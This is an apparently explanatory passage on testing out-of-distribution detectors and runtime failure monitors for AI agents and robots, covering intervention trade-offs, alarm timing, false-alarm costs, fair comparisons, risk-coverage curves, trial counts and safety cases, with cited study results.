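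## Testing whether holding back improves outcomes

A detector can predict failures accurately and still make an agent less successful, because an alarm helps only if the response to it works. Suppose an agent fails a share p of its tasks when nothing intervenes. If responding to alarms rescues a share r of those failures and spoils a share d of the successes, the success rate changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d.

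Responding therefore helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d).

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model to monitor other agents and predict failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or told the agent it was likely to fail. On HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, these interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%, and two other agents did not improve. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agents failed more than 80% of the time, the best result was a rise from 5.8% to 8.6%.

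In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the rule predicted that responding would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and responding did help slightly. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot like this before deployment. But the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks, which leaves few cases for estimating d.

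A failure score also doesn't show whether the task can still be rescued. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point, then compared continuing, handing over to an expert and giving up from there. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and giving up in 48%. They then trained a controller on the results of such replays. On 300 new tasks, with a stronger model as the expert, this controller handed over less often than one based on failure scores (35% against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%).

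### Alarms that come too late

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) examined how OOD detection affects safety. They trained a simulated robot arm to move a box to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 familiar episodes. They then ran 100 episodes under each of five changes absent from training. They counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

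The study compared three detectors, one based on distance to the nearest training state, one on prediction error over several steps, and one on one-step prediction error. All three separated the changed episodes from normal ones well by the usual measure, with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90.

Haider and colleagues tested whether the alarms came in time. They set each detector's threshold to accept 99% of familiar steps, then replayed every dangerous episode, freezing the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the accident no longer happened. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before the last step at which freezing the arm prevented the accident.

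| Change | Dangerous episodes | Preventable by freezing | Average warning needed, in steps | Dangerous episodes with a timely alarm, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 81% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 92% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 32% |

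On average, the three detectors gave timely alarms in 52%, 55% and 65% of dangerous episodes. Their false-positive rates averaged 81% to 85%, so they would also have interrupted most episodes that needed no intervention. These rates are probably high partly because a 1% false-alarm rate per step adds up over an episode, as calculated earlier.

With the moving box, the fallback was the main limit, because freezing could not prevent most of the accidents, however early the arm froze. The heavy-box results show why a test should count accidents separately from failed tasks. The arm completed the task in 82 of those 100 episodes, but 30 were dangerous, so in at least 12 it dropped the box and still delivered it.

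Haider and colleagues scored the alarms against replays and did not let a detector trigger the fallback during a run. Later studies have gone further.

### What an alarm is worth

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the full state of a simulated robot arm and its policy at regular points, then ran the simulation forward from those points more than 128,000 times. The arm either continued or first followed a short recovery script, which in some cases lowered and released the object before the arm pulled back. In 14 of one policy's 66 failures, there was a point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. Adding the script raised the number of such failures to 34. With a deliberately weakened version of the policy, however, the script made recovery less likely.

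They also calculated when it is worthwhile to stop an attempt and start again. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the time a typical successful attempt takes. For one policy, which failed 13.7% of its attempts, stopping a failing attempt immediately reduced the total penalty by about 0.23, while an unnecessary reset increased it by about 1.24. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would therefore be worth using only if it raised false alarms in less than about 3% of successful attempts.

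A real monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for some time, caught 88% of failures. But its alarms came on average at step 133 of 220, which left less time to save, so intervening would have been worthwhile only with a false-alarm rate of 1.0% or less. The actual rate was 7.3%. Across all the monitors and test sets, measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. But when the researchers compared overall losses, no monitor did better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

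Every failure in this experiment was a timeout that damaged nothing, so stopping early could save only time. A monitor that prevented broken equipment could be worth using even with more false alarms. One monitor saved time overall in three of six tests with weakened policies, which failed more often.

### A check that did reduce accidents

In *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a robot checks each short sequence of movements before carrying it out and backs off briefly if the sequence looks dangerous, which avoids most of the drawbacks of resetting. The robot's own world model predicts the result, and a separate network estimates the risk. That network was trained on about 25,000 labelled examples, 7,392 of them dangerous. Each row of the table shows the results of 80 simulated trials with randomly varied scenes.

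| How the robot chose what to reject | Trials with a hazard | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected nothing | 27.5% | 78.8% |
| Rejected at random, as often as the risk network | 25.0% | 77.5% |
| Used the risk network | 10.0% | 82.5% |
| Rejected exactly the dangerous sequences | 3.8% | 85.0% |

Random rejection hardly helped, so most of the benefit came from rejecting the right sequences. The last row suggests that better detection could prevent more accidents, but that backing off would not prevent all of them.

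The risk network had trained on these four tasks, though not on these scenes. In a larger set of trials, the check cut hazards from 27.0% to 10.8% on the same tasks (a 60% reduction), but only from 29.8% to 17.3% on four new tasks (42%). On a real robot arm, after further training on 258 real examples, the check reduced hazards from 43 to 6 of 60 runs in deliberately dangerous set-ups. In five ordinary real tasks, the success rate was about the same with the check (74.0%) as without it (75.5%).

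### Running a fair comparison

A designer should first set aside some kinds of shift for the final test. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends holding out whole families of anomalies, because developers can fit a detector to the ones they know. If the courtyard robot's designer tuned the detector on ice, testing it on more ice would show little about how it handles wet leaves. The designer should also freeze the model, threshold and fallback before the test.

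The test has to run the complete system. As *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, an agent's actions affect its later inputs, so recordings of uninterrupted runs can't show what would happen after an alarm. One useful design, described in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Sena Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), runs the same scenarios with and without the monitor. Comparing the runs shows which accidents the monitor prevented and which interventions were unnecessary.

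The results should list successes, failures, incomplete runs, requests for help and delay separately, because a single success rate would not show whether holding back had turned failures into incomplete runs. They should also include the delay in the slowest runs, which an average can hide. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) advises reporting how often a robot intervenes together with details of its detector and calibration data, because both affect the result.

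Finally, the test needs simple alternatives for comparison. The table applies them to 10,000 deliveries, using the earlier assumptions about the courtyard robot.

| Robot | Detours | Failed crossings | Average value per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never holds back | 0 | 276 | 8.62 |
| Always takes the detour | 10,000 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Takes the detour at random, as often as the detector raises a flag | 670 | 258 | 8.44 |
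| Obeys the detector | 670 | 194 | 8.76 |

The robot that holds back at random has fewer failures than the one that never does, because it crosses less often. A fall in failures is therefore not enough to show that a detector works, and neither is beating random deferral. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a monitor with its scores deliberately reversed, and it still beat random alarms in all four comparisons, though it never beat doing nothing.

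### Risk, coverage and rare inputs

A risk-coverage curve shows how the system performs across the whole range of thresholds for acting, instead of at just one. Coverage is the share of cases in which the agent acts, and risk is the failure rate among those cases. To draw the curve, the designer ranks the cases from most to least trusted, accepts them in that order and plots the failure rate among the accepted cases against coverage.

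The courtyard robot has a risk of 2.8% at full coverage. Holding back when the detector flags a case lowers coverage to 93.3% and risk to 2.1%. If the robot held back at random, the risk would stay at about 2.8% at any coverage, so a useful detector's risk-coverage curve has to fall below that line. A curve drawn from recorded cases is valid only if holding back in one case doesn't affect the next. Otherwise, the designer has to rerun the system at each threshold.

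*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does something similar for an agent that controls a power network and hands over to a conventional optimiser when uncertain. With a target miss rate of 10%, the agent handed over 75.8% of episodes, which removed 94.0% of the excess cost from broken operating limits in critical states. With a target of 20%, it handed over 61.5% and removed 88.0%. Handing over episodes at random would remove a share of the cost roughly equal to the share of episodes handed over, so the agent's uncertainty did help it choose which episodes to hand over, but it still handed over most of them.

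AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are, but the share of flags that are correct does. For the courtyard detector, that share was about 27% when 2% of surfaces were unfamiliar. It would be 95% if half were unfamiliar and less than 2% if 0.1% were. For rare inputs, Sena Ferreira and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of OOD inputs flagged. This area depends on how common OOD inputs are, so the test set needs a realistic proportion of them.

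A score can also have a high AUROC without detecting faults. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' experiment, every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) warns that a score may have a high AUROC only because it identifies hard tasks, and recommends also comparing runs on the same task.

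### How many trials are enough

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if a robot completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

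The result applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 2% of courtyards have unfamiliar surfaces, about six of 300 deliveries will cross one. Six crossings without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 39% on those surfaces. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below the robot's 8% threshold, the designer would need at least 36 crossings without a failure.

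The trials must also be independent. Thirty crossings in each of ten courtyards provide less evidence than one crossing in each of 300 different courtyards, because the same patch of ice may affect all 30 crossings in a courtyard. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated how much their monitor added to the cost of a task. Treating each run as independent gave a range of 0.03 to 0.14 units. Grouping the runs by the ten tasks they came from widened the range to 0.02 to 0.28 units.

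Comparing two systems can take even more trials. In the courtyard example, obeying the detector reduces failures from 2.8% to 1.9% of deliveries. If each robot made a separate set of deliveries, the designer would need about 5,400 per robot to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a simulator could reproduce the surfaces accurately, replaying the same deliveries in it with and without the detector would reduce this to about 1,000, because only the flagged deliveries can turn out differently.

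### Signs of particular faults

The test records can also help a designer find out why holding back did not help.

| Fault | Sign in the records | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Failures fall but incompletions rise, with long periods in the fallback | In a simulator, resume stalled runs with the alarm off and count the successes |
| Repeated alarms | The same alarm returns after every fallback | See whether the agent had new evidence or a new plan before it tried again |
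| Late alarms | Accidents happen despite an alarm | Replay the run and start the fallback earlier |
| Questions that change nothing | The agent does the same thing after any answer | Replay the run with the opposite answer |

UNISafe's stalling, described earlier, fits the first row. Repeated alarms can lead to a stall, so Shan and colleagues' simulated robot stops permanently after three rejections in a row.

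Some alarms are late because the detector waits for more evidence. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested a monitor that accumulates evidence over many steps. Under some faults, the robot arm left its safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to stop it. But an alarm can be late even if the detector isn't slow. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that the chance to recover often ended so early that even randomly timed alarms came too late in about 73% of one policy's recoverable failures.

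Like a second look, a question can be useful even if the answer confirms the agent's plan, as long as a different answer would have changed the plan. People may also learn to ignore alerts if too many are needless.

### What a safety case needs

Hodge and colleagues explain how such results fit into a safety case, which combines documented evidence with a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment. For an autonomous system with learned components, it should include:

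- the conditions in which the system may operate, with limits on things such as rain and wind
- safety requirements for each learned component, based on how it could contribute to an accident
- measurable targets for the OOD detector, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a stated detection rate
- results from testers who are independent of the developers
- a plan for what each alarm triggers, and for monitoring and updating the system in use

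Someone must approve the case before deployment, and the operator must keep it up to date. For example, if the delivery company expanded to a colder city, it would have to revise the operating conditions and repeat the tests that depend on them.

Haider and colleagues add that the argument has to connect three claims: the designer understands what kinds of unknown situation may occur, the detector can find them, and the detector and fallback together reduce failures. Most of the research that Hodge and colleagues reviewed is about how OOD data affects the learned component, and much less of it is about how that in turn affects the whole system. Sena Ferreira and colleagues likewise call the link between perception errors and overall safety an unsolved problem.

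Other evidence is also limited. Hodge and colleagues found that standard test sets mainly cover images, and that examples of rare dangerous situations are scarce, partly because they can be dangerous to collect. Developers also struggle to estimate how often and how far a system will depart from its intended conditions.

Few of the reviewed papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the worst case, although a robot's safe speed depends on it. At 0.6 metres per second, the courtyard robot could stop on ice within about 43 centimetres if its detector responded within a tenth of a second. If the detector occasionally took a full second, the robot would need almost a metre and would slide onto the slope that begins 50 centimetres in.
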